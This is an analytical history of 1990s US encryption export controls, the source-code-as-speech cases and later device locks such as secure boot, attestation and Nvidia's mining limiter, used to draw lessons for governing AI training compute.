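Training a model is different because each adjustment to the weights, or step, starts from the result of the one before. Many computers can share the examples for one step, but in the standard method they must combine their results before any of them begins the next. For a model with ten billion weights at two bytes each, one computer's results for a single step fill 20 gigabytes. DESCHALL's telephone line would need 64 days to carry them, and a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would need more than two hours.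 If each step uses four million tokens, training on a trillion tokens of text takes 250,000 steps, and the home connection would need about 63 years for the uploads alone. Decentralised training is possible because engineers can compress the results or exchange them less often, but this takes hard work that a key search does not require.

Training a model also takes far more memory than searching for a key. The PC that found the first DES key had 16 megabytes of memory and needed to hold little more than a small program and a block of keys to try. A computer that trains the whole ten-billion-weight model needs 20 gigabytes for the weights alone, and more for the calculations. If no single computer has enough memory, several have to hold parts of the model and pass intermediate results to one another throughout each training step.

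Key searches also tolerate unreliable helpers. In the second 40-bit contest of 1995, volunteers took responsibility for 22% of the keys and never reported back, yet the group still found the right key in 32 hours. A server can reassign a missing block of keys to someone else, and anyone can check a winning key by decrypting the message with it. DESCHALL's program also had to send back evidence that it had searched its block, to guard against sabotage. In distributed AI training, a faulty or malicious contribution can alter the weights that everyone uses in the next step, and there is no single correct answer to check it against.

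Some tasks cannot be divided among computers. In 1999 Rivest set a puzzle called LCS35, choosing its size so that a solution would be possible by 2033. Clayton describes the puzzle as intrinsically sequential. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. Training falls somewhere between this puzzle and a key search, depending on the method and the speed of the connections between the machines.

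The clusters that GAO described are therefore a better comparison for AI training than the DES volunteers. Their owners put the computers in one place, connected them with fast links and ran calculations that required the machines to exchange data. A limit on the speed of each chip or computer would miss such a cluster, as the MTOPS limit did. A threshold for the total computation used in training would cover it, but an inspector would still have to discover that the machines were working together.

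## 1996–2000: how the controls ended, and what they had achieved

Between 1996 and 2000 the United States removed most of its export controls on encryption, usually by adding exceptions. Officials said at each stage that they were keeping the important controls, and they did keep some of them.

### From the State Department to the Commerce Department

On 15 November 1996 President Clinton ordered officials to move all non-military encryption products from the Munitions List to the Commerce list. The Commerce Department normally had to consider whether foreigners could already buy something equivalent, which helped exporters, but Clinton's order removed that requirement for encryption. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), he had determined that encryption exports might harm national security even where foreign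 companies sold comparable products, and that no court could examine the question without exposing classified information.

Exporters did gain a deadline, but it was weak because the department had to either decide within 90 days or refer the application to the president, who had no time limit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's bulletin *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996) pointed out that the order did not change which kinds of product companies could export. The key recovery bargain that Gore had announced in October made that change.

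Under the new rules, putting an encryption program on a website that foreigners could reach counted as exporting it. Printed source code remained exempt, but officials reserved the right to control printed code that a scanner could easily read. They said they treated encryption more strictly than other software because of what it could do on a computer, not because of any ideas it might convey. Government lawyers made the same argument in court.

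### The Wassenaar decision and the bills in Congress

In September 1998, two months after EFF's machine broke a DES key, Gore announced that companies could export 56-bit products almost anywhere. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) lists the other concessions that took effect that December. Companies could sell products with 128-bit keys to banks, health-care organisations and online merchants in 46 countries, and could send them to their own foreign subsidiaries. Exporters of key recovery products no longer had to submit business plans.

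The United States also wanted its allies to adopt similar limits, so that foreign companies could not take business from American ones. On 3 December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and on goods with military uses, agreed on common rules for encryption. The rules lifted controls on products with keys of up to 56 bits and on mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. They also ended an exemption for general software that had let members export mass-market encryption programs with keys of any length. The agreement therefore loosened the controls on hardware but tightened them on mass-market software.

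Both sides could therefore claim to have won. In the Commerce Department's *U.S. Applauds Agreement on Encryption in International Export Control* (1998), the American envoy, David Aaron, said the decision went a long way towards "leveling the playing field for exporters". The German economics ministry said the controls had become looser and, according to *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar* (1998), stressed that some states had failed to make key recovery a condition. The internet's technical standards bodies agreed with neither government and, in the IAB's *1998 Statements on Cryptography* (1998), deplored the agreement for further limiting the availability of encryption software.

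The agreement was weaker than the American government needed. Each member applied its own licensing laws to encryption above the new limits, so a government could still license its companies to sell strong encryption if it wanted to. IT World Canada's *Groups condemn Wassenaar crypto pact* reported that the agreement also exempted software generally available to the public.

Meanwhile, supporters of the software industry in Congress backed two bills, a new version of SAFE and another called PROTECT, that would have removed most of the controls. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, said that SAFE would make only spies safe. He objected mainly because the bills would have ended the requirements that companies show the government a product before exporting it and report afterwards where it had gone. His department was ready to ask the president for a veto, and neither bill became law.

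### The repeal

On 16 September 1999 the administration announced a policy that gave exporters much of what the bills had promised but kept the two requirements Hamre wanted. Under the policy, companies could export encryption with keys of any length to private customers once the government had reviewed the product (White House, 1999). The policy took effect on 14 January 2000. The table shows the main exports that companies could make at each stage without a separate licence for each sale.

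| From | Exports allowed |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys |
| January 1997 | 56-bit products, if the company promised to develop key recovery |
| December 1998 | 56-bit products; 128-bit products for certain industries in 46 countries |
| January 2000 | Keys of any length for private customers; retail products for governments too |
| October 2000 | Keys of any length for governments as well, in the European Union and eight other countries |

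Under the new system described in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), a company submitted its product for a single technical review. The company could start selling to private customers abroad thirty days after the bureau received a complete application, unless the bureau told it otherwise. The bureau said that it used these reviews to decide which rules applied to a product, not to delay or refuse a sale. If a product had already passed a review with a short key, the company could switch to a longer one by sending a letter certifying that nothing else about the encryption had changed.

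Programmers who published their source code for free did not need a review. They only had to email the bureau a copy of the code or the address where they had posted it, and they did not have to keep foreigners from downloading it. Six years earlier, the State Department had suggested changing a file's name every few minutes to prevent foreign downloads.

Some controls remained in force. The new exceptions did not allow encryption exports to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria. Companies still had to report many of their foreign sales, and they needed a licence to sell non-retail products to foreign governments. When a reporter asked why the administration had kept that licence requirement, Commerce Secretary William Daley mentioned foreign policy, and Hamre added, "Because we insisted on it."

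Foreign governments were among the most important targets of American intelligence, and sales to them were easier to control than sales to private users, because a company that sells a specialised system to a ministry knows who the customer is and often has to maintain the system for years. In October 2000 the United States dropped this requirement too for the European Union and eight other countries, including Japan and Australia.

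### The court cases on source code as speech

While officials were rewriting the rules, three Americans asked the courts to strike them down. They argued that source code is speech, so the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to license it. Lawyers have since asked whether the same is true of AI model weights.

In 1996, a federal judge in Washington ruled against Philip Karn, the engineer who could export a textbook on encryption but not the disk of code that came with it. The judge assumed for the sake of argument that the code was speech, but held that the government could still restrict the disk because it aimed to limit the spread of working encryption, not to suppress an idea. After Clinton moved encryption to the Commerce list, an appeals court sent the case back for reconsideration under the new rules.

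Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit was more successful. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had devised a cipher called Snuffle and described it in an academic paper, a program and step-by-step English instructions. He asked the State Department whether he could publish them, and it told him he needed a licence for all three. He sued, and a district judge ruled for him three times in 1996 and 1997, first finding that code was speech, then ruling against the State Department's rules and finally against the Commerce Department's.

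The government appealed. In May 1999, in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of three judges in California upheld the last of these rulings by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher's opinion had two main steps:

1. **Source code can be expression.** A programmer writes source code in a language that people can read, and a computer cannot run it until another program has translated it. Cryptographers use it to state their methods precisely, much as economists use graphs. The government replied that code also makes a computer do things. Fletcher answered that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this would not give officials the power to license speech.
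2. **The licensing system lacked the necessary safeguards.** Earlier cases allowed officials to review speech before publication only if they decided within a short, fixed time, if a court could quickly review the decision, and if the government had to go to court and prove its case. The encryption rules met none of these conditions. An application could wait on the president's desk indefinitely, and an applicant could not challenge a refusal in court.

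The decision covered only source code as cryptographers use it, whereas a customer who bought a web browser got a translated version that only a computer could readily use. According to Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), the panel stressed that not all software is expression. The majority was also fragile. Nelson dissented in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, arguing that the basic function of encryption source code is to control computers. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher but saw merit in the dissent, according to Internet Library, a website on internet law.

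The third case concerned Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to put encryption programs on his website. A district judge held that source code was not expressive enough for the First Amendment to protect it. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley*, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But Chief Judge Boyce Martin added that national security can outweigh protected speech, and that the evidence did not settle whether it did in this case. The court sent the case back for a decision under the rules of January 2000.

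None of the three cases settled the question for the whole country. On 30 September 1999, two weeks after the White House announcement, the Ninth Circuit withdrew its panel's opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The rehearing never produced a ruling because the new rules freed most of the code in dispute. *Junger* remained good law, but a federal appeals court's decision binds only the courts in its region, in this case four states. The Supreme Court never took up the question.

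### Why the government gave up

The White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999) records the reasons officials gave for the repeal on the day they announced it. Steinberg said the policy would let American industry compete effectively with foreign companies. Hamre denied that companies had forced the change, and said his own department, Defense, had written the first draft. He argued that the old rules, which varied by country, industry and key length, had become so complicated that they led to mistakes. He also said the Defense Department needed strong encryption itself because it depended on computer networks more than any other organisation.

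We should not put too much weight on these explanations. Attorney General Janet Reno said in her prepared remarks that the policy "substantially relaxes export controls". When a reporter then asked whether it relaxed the restrictions on encryption, she said no.

*Commercial losses and foreign supply* probably mattered most. They are hard to separate, because American companies lose few sales to a control unless foreigners sell something similar. Clinton's 1996 order had told officials that they need not consider foreign products, but by January 2000 they were clearly considering them. Some companies feared that the European Union would let its members export encryption freely to one another and to other friendly countries. The Commerce Department promised that American exporters would not be at a disadvantage if that happened, and in October it freed exports to the European Union and the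 eight other countries. This explanation fits what Jarvis and Martin heard from the officials and campaigners they interviewed, most of whom gave industry the main credit.

*Litigation* explains less of the repeal. When the administration announced it, no court order was in force against the rules, because the government had obtained a stay while it appealed. Even a final victory for Bernstein would have covered only source code, and companies mostly exported finished programs. Vermeer writes that legislation and First Amendment cases reduced the government's ability to enforce the controls, but Congress never passed the bills. The cases probably explain why the new rules treated freely published source code so generously. They also put pressure on the remaining controls, since a foreign company could have turned any published American source code into its own product.

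*Technical failure* explains why the permitted key length kept rising, but not why the government gave up setting one. When volunteers broke 40-bit and 56-bit keys, officials could respond by raising the limit, as they did with fast computers. They did so until 1999, and each new limit stayed within reach of American intelligence. Blaze and colleagues estimated in 1996 that an agency with a $300 million machine could find a 56-bit key in 12 seconds. At that rate, the same machine would need about 51 minutes to find a 64-bit key and nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ years to find a 128-bit key. The earlier concessions therefore did little to weaken the agencies, while the repeal of 1999 allowed companies to sell foreigners encryption that no agency could break by trying keys.

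No official at the briefing said the government was giving up because private users had ignored the rules. The government could have kept limiting the encryption that came with most people's software, but the drawbacks were growing. The repeal is therefore evidence that such a control can become too burdensome to keep, not that it has no effect.

### How long the controls delayed strong encryption

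Intelligence officials had hoped only to delay the spread of strong encryption, so the fair test of the controls is how much they delayed it.

In its report for 2000, the Commerce Department said that the encryption controls had achieved their purpose of restricting exports that would harm American interests. This is nearly true by definition, because a licensing system restricts exports whenever it refuses a licence. The department also argued that the controls could be very effective because only a few countries had the technology for highly sophisticated encryption. But Hoffman and colleagues had just found encryption products from 35 countries, and many of these products were stronger than DES.

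A lot of encryption was already leaving the country legally. By its own figures, the department approved 1,517 licence applications in the 1999 fiscal year, covering exports worth about $3.7 billion. It refused 20, worth about $13 million, and returned 212 without a decision. Like the earlier licensing figures, these leave out companies that never applied.

Vermeer judges that the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption but did not stop motivated users. His judgement is careful, but it is not independent evidence, because he bases it on the National Research Council's 1996 report. The committee that wrote it could not separate the effect of the controls from that of a lack of interest in security.

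Bernstein writes in *The sins of the 90s* that in the late 1990s 95% of connections using SSL, the standard method of encrypting web traffic, were limited to 512-bit RSA keys. This was the longest public key that the 1992 agreement allowed in exported mass-market software. The limit therefore strongly affected the quality of encryption that people used without thinking about it, including people who could legally have used something better.

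Events after the repeal suggest that the controls were not the main reason people went without encryption. In 2010, ten years after companies became free to export strong encryption, Facebook had half a billion users, yet Bernstein cites reports from that year that connections to the site were not encrypted at all. Large e-mail providers did not build in programs like PGP either. Whittaker (2024), in *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, dates the big change to 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed how much the agency was collecting. Technology companies wanted to regain their customers' trust, so they encrypted more web traffic and added strong encryption to the iPhone and Android operating systems.

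Strong encryption therefore became the default about fourteen years after the government stopped preventing it. The controls may have caused some of that delay, because companies had built their products and habits around weak encryption. But companies that make money from their users' data also have their own reasons not to encrypt it. The 1990s controls probably delayed strong encryption in exported software by several years, and they probably did not delay its everyday use by much more.

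### The weak ciphers left in later systems

The controls also caused problems that appeared only after the government abandoned them. Engineers in the 1990s wrote weak "export-grade" ciphers into technical standards so that American and exported products could work together. After 2000 nobody needed these ciphers, but many programs still supported them, because removing an old option can prevent a program from connecting to an old machine.

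In 2015 researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that exploited this. When a browser connects to a website, the two first agree on which cipher to use. An attacker who controls part of the network between them can alter those first messages and request export-grade encryption from the website. In FREAK, the website sends a 512-bit RSA key, and a faulty browser accepts it even though it did not request one. The attacker splits the key's large number into its two primes, as in the toy example with 33, and can then read the traffic. Logjam is a similar attack on Diffie and Hellman's method for agreeing on a secret key.

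Both attacks got computers that supported strong encryption to use the weak kind that Americans had once designed for foreigners, without breaking the strong encryption itself. People in the United States were as exposed as anyone else, fifteen years after the end of the rule that had made the weak kind necessary.

Vermeer also links the practice of offering a weaker cipher for export to flaws that researchers reported in 2023 in TETRA, a radio standard that police and other emergency services use in many countries. But TETRA is a European standard, so American rules were at most part of the cause. These flaws may be harder to fix, because updating a police force's radios takes much more work than updating a browser.

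These flaws show that a weakness can last longer than the rule that created it, but they don't show how much harm the weakness did. Vermeer calls the vulnerabilities significant without estimating how many systems they affected or how often anyone exploited them. He also mentions a lasting loss of trust in the government, especially the NSA, among the people who build security products, which is even harder to measure.

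### Police and intelligence access after the repeal

Officials had warned for years that uncontrolled encryption would protect criminals, and they stood by that warning when they changed the policy. Reno acknowledged that the change would lead more terrorists and criminals to use encryption. She said this could mean the difference between success and catastrophic failure when investigators were trying to stop an attack or find a kidnapped child.

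The administration responded by proposing to help investigators get around encryption. It sent Congress the Cyberspace Electronic Security Act, a bill that would have let the police keep their technical methods secret in court and would have funded a centre at the FBI to help other police forces. The ACLU's *Clinton Administration Relaxes Encryption Rules* (1999) put the extra money for the centre at $80 million. The bill would have given the police no new power to demand evidence, and Reno said she hoped their existing powers would be enough.

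For about ten years after the controls ended, encryption seems to have done little to hinder investigators, though most people still did not encrypt their calls and messages. The wiretap count that Blaze looked up in 2011 included no case in which encryption had kept investigators from the evidence.

Police could also get a lot of evidence from companies. Whittaker describes the case of Jessica Burgess, a mother in Nebraska who helped her daughter get an abortion. Meta, which owns Facebook, gave police the mother and daughter's unencrypted messages, and these became key evidence in convicting both. Strong encryption had been legal all along, but it did not protect these messages because Meta could read them.

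Intelligence agencies also had other ways to get data. Whittaker cites documents that Snowden leaked about BULLRUN, a programme under which the NSA worked with technology companies to get data and tried to weaken encryption where it could not get the data that way. The NSA allegedly paid the company RSA $10 million to put a flaw in software that RSA sold. Bernstein writes that the NSA and the CIA had secretly bought Crypto AG, a maker of cipher machines, as early as 1970, and sabotaged the encryption it sold.

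Police found it harder to get access to messages once companies began encrypting them in a way that even the companies could not read. In February 2024 Nevada's attorney general asked a court to stop Meta from offering this kind of encryption to children on its Messenger service. The judge rejected the request, though the case continued. Requests like this suggest that police have lost access they value, but they lost it mainly because a few large companies changed their default settings, years after encryption could be freely exported.

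### Whether 1999 was a victory

Campaigners usually remember 1999 as the year they won. Whittaker calls the repeal an important win, but argues that campaigners won less than they thought and that its legacy was "to trade privacy for encryption".

Whittaker's argument starts with the Clinton administration's 1997 plan for online commerce, which endorsed advertising as a source of revenue and put no limits on how companies could watch their users. Online shops also needed encryption to protect payments, and the repeal gave it to them. Companies could decide where to use it, and they quickly encrypted credit-card payments but seldom encrypted personal messages in a way that kept the companies themselves from reading them. Meanwhile they collected more data than any government could have gathered on its own, and governments could ask them for it. Whittaker suspects this is why officials were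 willing to give up control of encryption, though she says she has no hard proof.

Whittaker says in her talk that without the repeal, the enormous growth of encrypted commerce and of corporate databases "would not have been possible". Bernstein, who had spent years in court fighting the export controls, replies that both were growing quickly while the controls were still in force. Amazon's revenue rose from about $16 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999, when nearly all encrypted web connections used weak keys. Credit agencies and marketing firms were already compiling files on millions of Americans in the 1960s. Bernstein objects that Whittaker doesn't explain how stronger encryption would have caused any of this.

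He also denies that the campaigners saw only the government as a threat. *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, a well-known 1993 statement of their views, warned that people could not expect corporations to give them privacy either. The first brief in his own case, from 1995, discussed keeping private information from criminals as well as the state.

Bernstein's argument about causes is more convincing than Whittaker's. He points out that shops and banks have survived many other serious security failures, and Whittaker offers no evidence that weak encryption would have stopped them. Facebook's growth without encryption is also evidence against her view. However, Bernstein's Amazon figures do not prove that online commerce could have kept growing for another twenty years with 512-bit keys, which became easier to break every year.

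Bernstein does not dispute Whittaker's other claim, that the repeal gave companies and programmers permission to use strong encryption but most people still had only what came with the products they used. His own example of Facebook supports it. The export controls had also influenced ordinary users through the few companies that chose the default settings. After 1999 those companies still chose for most people, but the government no longer limited what they could choose.

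## 1998–2026: locks on what consumer devices may run

Of the encryption controls of the 1990s, only the Clipper chip put a restriction inside the machine. Film studios, console makers and phone companies later tried to do the same, sometimes with the help of the law.

The novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow (2011) argued that such attempts have a common flaw: nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except one. He made the argument in *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk at a hackers' conference in Berlin.

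### Doctorow's argument

Doctorow argued that asking for a computer that cannot run spreadsheets is much more like asking for a wheel that works for everyone except bank robbers than like banning hands-free phones in cars. No law could produce such a wheel, and a computer has no spreadsheet part to take out, because the same hardware runs every program. Lawmakers tend to find the request reasonable because they think of a program as a feature, like the car phone. A ban on car phones would still leave people with useful cars, since the phone is one feature of a specialised machine.

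To restrict what a computer runs, a manufacturer has to add software that either stops the forbidden program or blocks everything the manufacturer has not approved. Both kinds have to overrule the owner, who could otherwise delete them. Doctorow calls the result a fully functional computer with spyware on it. His best example is Sony's music CDs, six million by his count, that secretly installed a program on customers' computers. The program interrupted attempts to read the sound files and hid itself from the owner.

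Doctorow expected demand for such locks to grow as cars, radios and medical devices became computers, because industries far more powerful than Hollywood would then ask for them. He also predicted that bans on particular programs would be "wholly ineffective". In a later essay, *Dead canary in the coalmine*, he called the general-purpose nature of computers "an iron law of nature".

Computer science supports part of this. Suppose somebody wrote a checker that could examine any program and always tell correctly whether it would ever do some forbidden thing. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the forbidden thing only if the checker's answer is no. Whatever the answer, it is wrong, so no such checker can exist. (Strictly, the proof applies to computers with unlimited memory, but checking every possible behaviour of a real one is hopeless in practice.)

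However, the proof rules out only a perfect checker that judges programs before they run. A device can still monitor a program as it runs and interrupt it, or run only programs on an approved list. How well these methods work depends on engineering and on how badly people want to get around them.

EFF-Austin's *Not a war on computing* replied to Doctorow that industry needs fast, adaptable processors too much to make war on them. It predicted that heavy computing would move from desktops to the cloud, where customers rent machines over the internet. These points may explain why companies would not bother to lock every PC, but they do not show whether companies could do so.

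### Laws on copy protection

In 1998 Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act to implement a 1996 treaty. The act made it illegal to break a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, or to distribute tools for breaking one. Copying a film had long been an offence, but now a program that unlocked the film could be illegal too, even if its user had bought the disc.

The best-known test concerned DVDs. The studios encrypted films with 40-bit keys, the old export limit, and licensed the decryption technology to companies that made players. In October 1999 a program called DeCSS appeared on the internet. It decrypted the films, so people could copy them or watch them on computers for which nobody sold a licensed player. Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, helped write it.

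Eight studios sued the publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, which had posted the program. A federal judge in New York ordered him to remove it and to stop linking to other copies, and an appeals court upheld the order in November 2001. The appeals judges agreed with the *Bernstein* and *Junger* judges that code is speech, but held that Congress could restrict this program because of what it did on a computer. Norwegian prosecutors charged Johansen, but two courts acquitted him in 2003.

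DeCSS remained available after the rulings. People copied it to other sites, and some printed it on T-shirts. But the act had more effect on companies. In 2009 another federal judge stopped RealNetworks from selling a program that saved DVDs to a hard disk. Anyone who looked for a free copying program could find one, but established companies could not build the feature into products they sold. The encryption export rules had divided users in much the same way, between those who looked for free programs and those who relied on commercial products.

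The studios wanted the next law to cover the devices themselves. In March 2002, U.S. Senator Fritz Hollings introduced the *Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act*, a bill that would have required copy protection in every "digital media device". The bill defined these as any hardware or software that reproduces copyrighted works in digital form, makes them visible or audible, or retrieves them for other hardware or software that does. This definition covered practically every computer and many programs, including web browsers.

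The bill would have worked in this order:

1. Device makers, copyright owners and consumer groups had a year to agree on a security standard.
2. If they agreed, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would turn their standard into a regulation. If they did not, it would write one itself.
3. A year after the FCC published the regulation, nobody could sell a device without the standard technology.
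4. From then on, nobody could knowingly remove or alter that technology either.

Even if the industries had agreed at once, the bill's sales ban would not have begun for about two and a half years. The bill also exempted devices that consumers already owned, so the old, unrestricted computers would have stayed in use until they wore out.

Holland & Knight (2002), a law firm, reported that Hollings thought the industries could settle the matter themselves and meant the bill to push them to do so. The computer industry objected strongly. CCIA (2002), a trade association, said that manufacturers would need the FCC's written approval to improve their products, and that illegal copying would continue anyway. USENIX's *S. 2048*, a conference slide about the bill, warned that it would probably outlaw general-purpose computers and open-source media players, whose users can read and change the code.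 Yet the bill also required any software in the standard to be open source, so users could have read the lock's code, though changing it would have been an offence. The chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee refused to support the bill, and it never became law.

The FCC then tried a narrower rule without Congress. In November 2003 it required digital television receivers, including computers that could receive broadcasts, to recognise a "broadcast flag", a code in the television signal indicating that the receiver should not allow the programme to be passed on. The rule applied to equipment made from July 2005.

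Nine library and consumer groups challenged the FCC's broadcast flag rule, according to the judgment in FindLaw's *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission*. A librarian at North Carolina State University gave the court an example of what the flag would block. Her library helped a professor post short clips of a Spanish-language talk show on a password-protected site for distance-learning students. The FCC did not dispute that this was lawful, but a receiver that obeyed the flag could not distinguish it from piracy.

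In May 2005 the judges struck down the rule because Congress had given the FCC power over receivers only while they were receiving a broadcast, not over what they did with the programme afterwards. The judges did not consider whether the rule conflicted with copyright law or was unreasonable, so Congress could still have passed such a rule itself. *Copyright Protection of Digital Television* (Welborn, 2005) explained the ruling to members of Congress within days.

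The Hollings bill and the broadcast flag show that device makers will fight a lock that mainly benefits somebody else. Neither took effect, so they are not evidence that compulsory locks fail in use.

### Signed software, secure boot and remote attestation

Manufacturers had more success with locks they wanted themselves. Most of these locks depend on digital signatures, which use public-key encryption in reverse. Suppose the manufacturer wants to approve a program using the toy RSA example, where the public numbers are 33 and 3 and the private number is 7.

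1. It calculates a fingerprint of the program, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program. Say the fingerprint is 4.
2. It raises 4 to the power of its private number, 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature.
3. The device raises 16 to the public power, 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4.
4. The device calculates the program's fingerprint for itself. If that is also 4, it runs the program.

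An owner who changes the program changes the fingerprint, and cannot make a new signature without the private number.

Signature checks are useless if the owner can replace the software that does them. *Secure boot* prevents this with a chain of checks that begins when the device is switched on. The first instructions are in the chip, where nobody can change them after manufacture. They check the signature on a small starting program, which checks the operating system, which checks each app. If a check fails, the device stops or goes into a repair mode.

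Whether this limits the owner depends on who chooses the keys. In his talk, Doctorow mentioned fears that secure boot on PCs would let repressive governments withhold signatures from operating systems that did not spy on users. On most PCs, though, the owner can turn secure boot off or add other keys, so it mainly protects against malicious software. Consoles and iPhones use the same method, but their owners can do neither.

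*Remote attestation* lets a distant computer check what software a device is running. As the device starts, a security chip records the fingerprint of each program in turn, and no program can erase the record until the next restart. When the owner connects to an online service, the service sends a random number, and the chip uses its own private key to sign the record and the number together. The service checks the signature, compares the record with a list of approved software, and refuses the connection if they do not match. Because the random number is different every time, the owner cannot reuse an answer saved before a change to the software.

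Attestation lets a service refuse to deal with a device that has run an unapproved program, though it does not stop anyone from running one. Refusal is a serious threat to someone who wants to play games online or use a bank's app, but it does not affect someone whose program needs no outside service. Some proposals for making AI chips report their location depend on similar signatures.

### How long the locks have lasted

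These locks have held for very different lengths of time. Apple began selling the iPhone in June 2007, and within weeks owners were running programs that Apple had not approved. The lock on Nintendo's Switch console lasted about thirteen months, from March 2017 until researchers published a flaw in the permanent instructions in its chip. Nintendo corrected the flaw in new consoles but could not repair those it had already sold, because the instructions were designed so that nobody could change them.

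Sony's PlayStation 3, released in November 2006, kept out copied games for almost four years. For most of that time Sony let owners install the Linux operating system, so hobbyists who wanted to run their own programs had little reason to attack the lock. Sony withdrew this option in April 2010, after a hacker had used it to get into protected parts of the system, and methods of running copied games appeared that summer. Microsoft's Xbox One, released in November 2013, kept out copied games for more than ten years. From 2016 Microsoft let owners run their own programs in a separate mode. Allowing owners to run their own programs plausibly helps protect a lock, because hobbyists then have less reason to join pirates in attacking it, but two consoles are too few to prove this.

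Much of the difference between early and later locks comes from software updates. When someone finds a flaw, the manufacturer fixes it in the next version of the software, and the device then rejects older versions. Owners who want to keep using the flaw must refuse the update, and eventually they can't run new games and apps. Online checks add to these losses, because the manufacturer can ban an altered console from its network. Both methods work only while the owner wants something from the manufacturer, such as new games or network access.

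Manufacturers also have a strong commercial motive to maintain these locks. Console makers often earn little on the machine and take a share of every game sold for it, so each copied game costs them money. They keep paying engineers to repair the lock for as long as the console sells. Apple takes a commission on many sales through its App Store, and for years it didn't let iPhone owners get apps anywhere else. In 2024 European Union law forced Apple to loosen this lock by accepting rival stores in Europe, though it still checks and signs the apps they sell.

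Phones that run Google's Android have always been more open, because their owners can install apps from any source, a practice called sideloading. In August 2025 Google announced that every developer would have to verify their identity, whichever store they used. Jacobs reports in *Android won't kill sideloading after all* that developers would have to supply a legal name, address, email and phone number, and sometimes an official identity document. After open-source programmers protested that the plan would effectively end sideloading, Google promised in November 2025 to let experienced users bypass the check.

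Android's developer verification rule took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, for apps from seven participating stores. To install an unregistered app, a user turns on a setting meant for developers, confirms their identity to the phone, restarts it and waits 24 hours. The user can then allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). Installing an app from a connected computer avoids the wait. In November Google announced that it would extend the rule to the rest of the world from January 2027 and, over several months, to apps from every source (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*).

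A day's delay will not stop anyone determined to install something. Google says the delay is meant for people being pressed by a scammer to install a malicious app, and a day may be enough for them to have second thoughts. In a poll by the website Android Authority, 82% of respondents thought the procedure excessive or said that it made Android less open, though enthusiasts who answer such polls are not typical phone owners.

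Help Net Security's *Android developers just got a new verification layer* (2026) reports that Google's check confirms who the developer is and does not review what the app does, so it also does not ban any kind of program. But it lets Google connect nearly every app to a named person. Pogorelec reports Google's figure that registered apps already account for more than 99% of installations. A government that later wanted to suppress a particular app would know whom to threaten, and could press Google to cancel the registration. Most people would then lose easy access to the app, except those who knew about the bypass.

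### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Consoles and phones block almost everything their makers have not approved. In 2021 the chip company Nvidia sold graphics cards for home computers that would run any program but run one kind of calculation slowly. This attempt was closer to what Doctorow had called impossible.

Miners of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, earned coins by having their computers repeat a particular calculation as fast as possible, and graphics cards were good at it. During the price boom of 2020–21, miners bought so many cards that gamers could not get them. NVIDIA's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that the company's next card, the RTX 3060, would mine Ethereum at about half speed. The driver, the software through which a computer controls the card, would detect features of the mining calculation and slow it down. Miners could buy a separate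 range of cards with no connection for a screen.

ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining* noted that the limit covered only Ethereum's method and close relatives, so a card could mine some other currencies at full speed. The limit also looked fragile. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* warned that miners needed to alter only one driver, which everyone could then copy. Nvidia's spokesman, quoted in TechSpot's *Nvidia removes driver that bypassed the RTX 3060's Ethereum mining limiter*, answered that the driver, the chip and the card's permanent software checked one another through a "secure handshake".

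The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February 2021. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia released a driver for developers that left out much of the card's limit on mining. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explains that Nvidia could not undo the mistake because the cards accepted the driver's genuine Nvidia signature, the driver had no expiry date, and people had already copied it. Some other checks still worked, including one that made it harder to run many cards in one computer. Smith put the profit from an unrestricted card at about $5 a day. At that rate, a miner with a thousand cards would have gained roughly $2,500 a day by removing the limit.

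From May 2021 Nvidia sold new versions of the RTX 3060 and of three more powerful cards with the limit built in. AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* reports that the three more powerful cards would not work with drivers older than a set version, so the faulty driver would not work on them. But Wuebbling's announcement for Nvidia, *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, confirmed that cards already sold would keep their full speed.

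| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | Nvidia sells the first limited card |
| March 2021 | Nvidia's own driver removes much of the limit |
| May 2021 | Nvidia sells new versions that reject the faulty driver |
| Within weeks | Mining programs recover 70–80% of full speed on some cards |
| 7 May 2022 | The mining company NiceHash announces full speed on some cards |
| 19 May 2022 | NiceHash announces that it has undone 90% of the limit's latest version |

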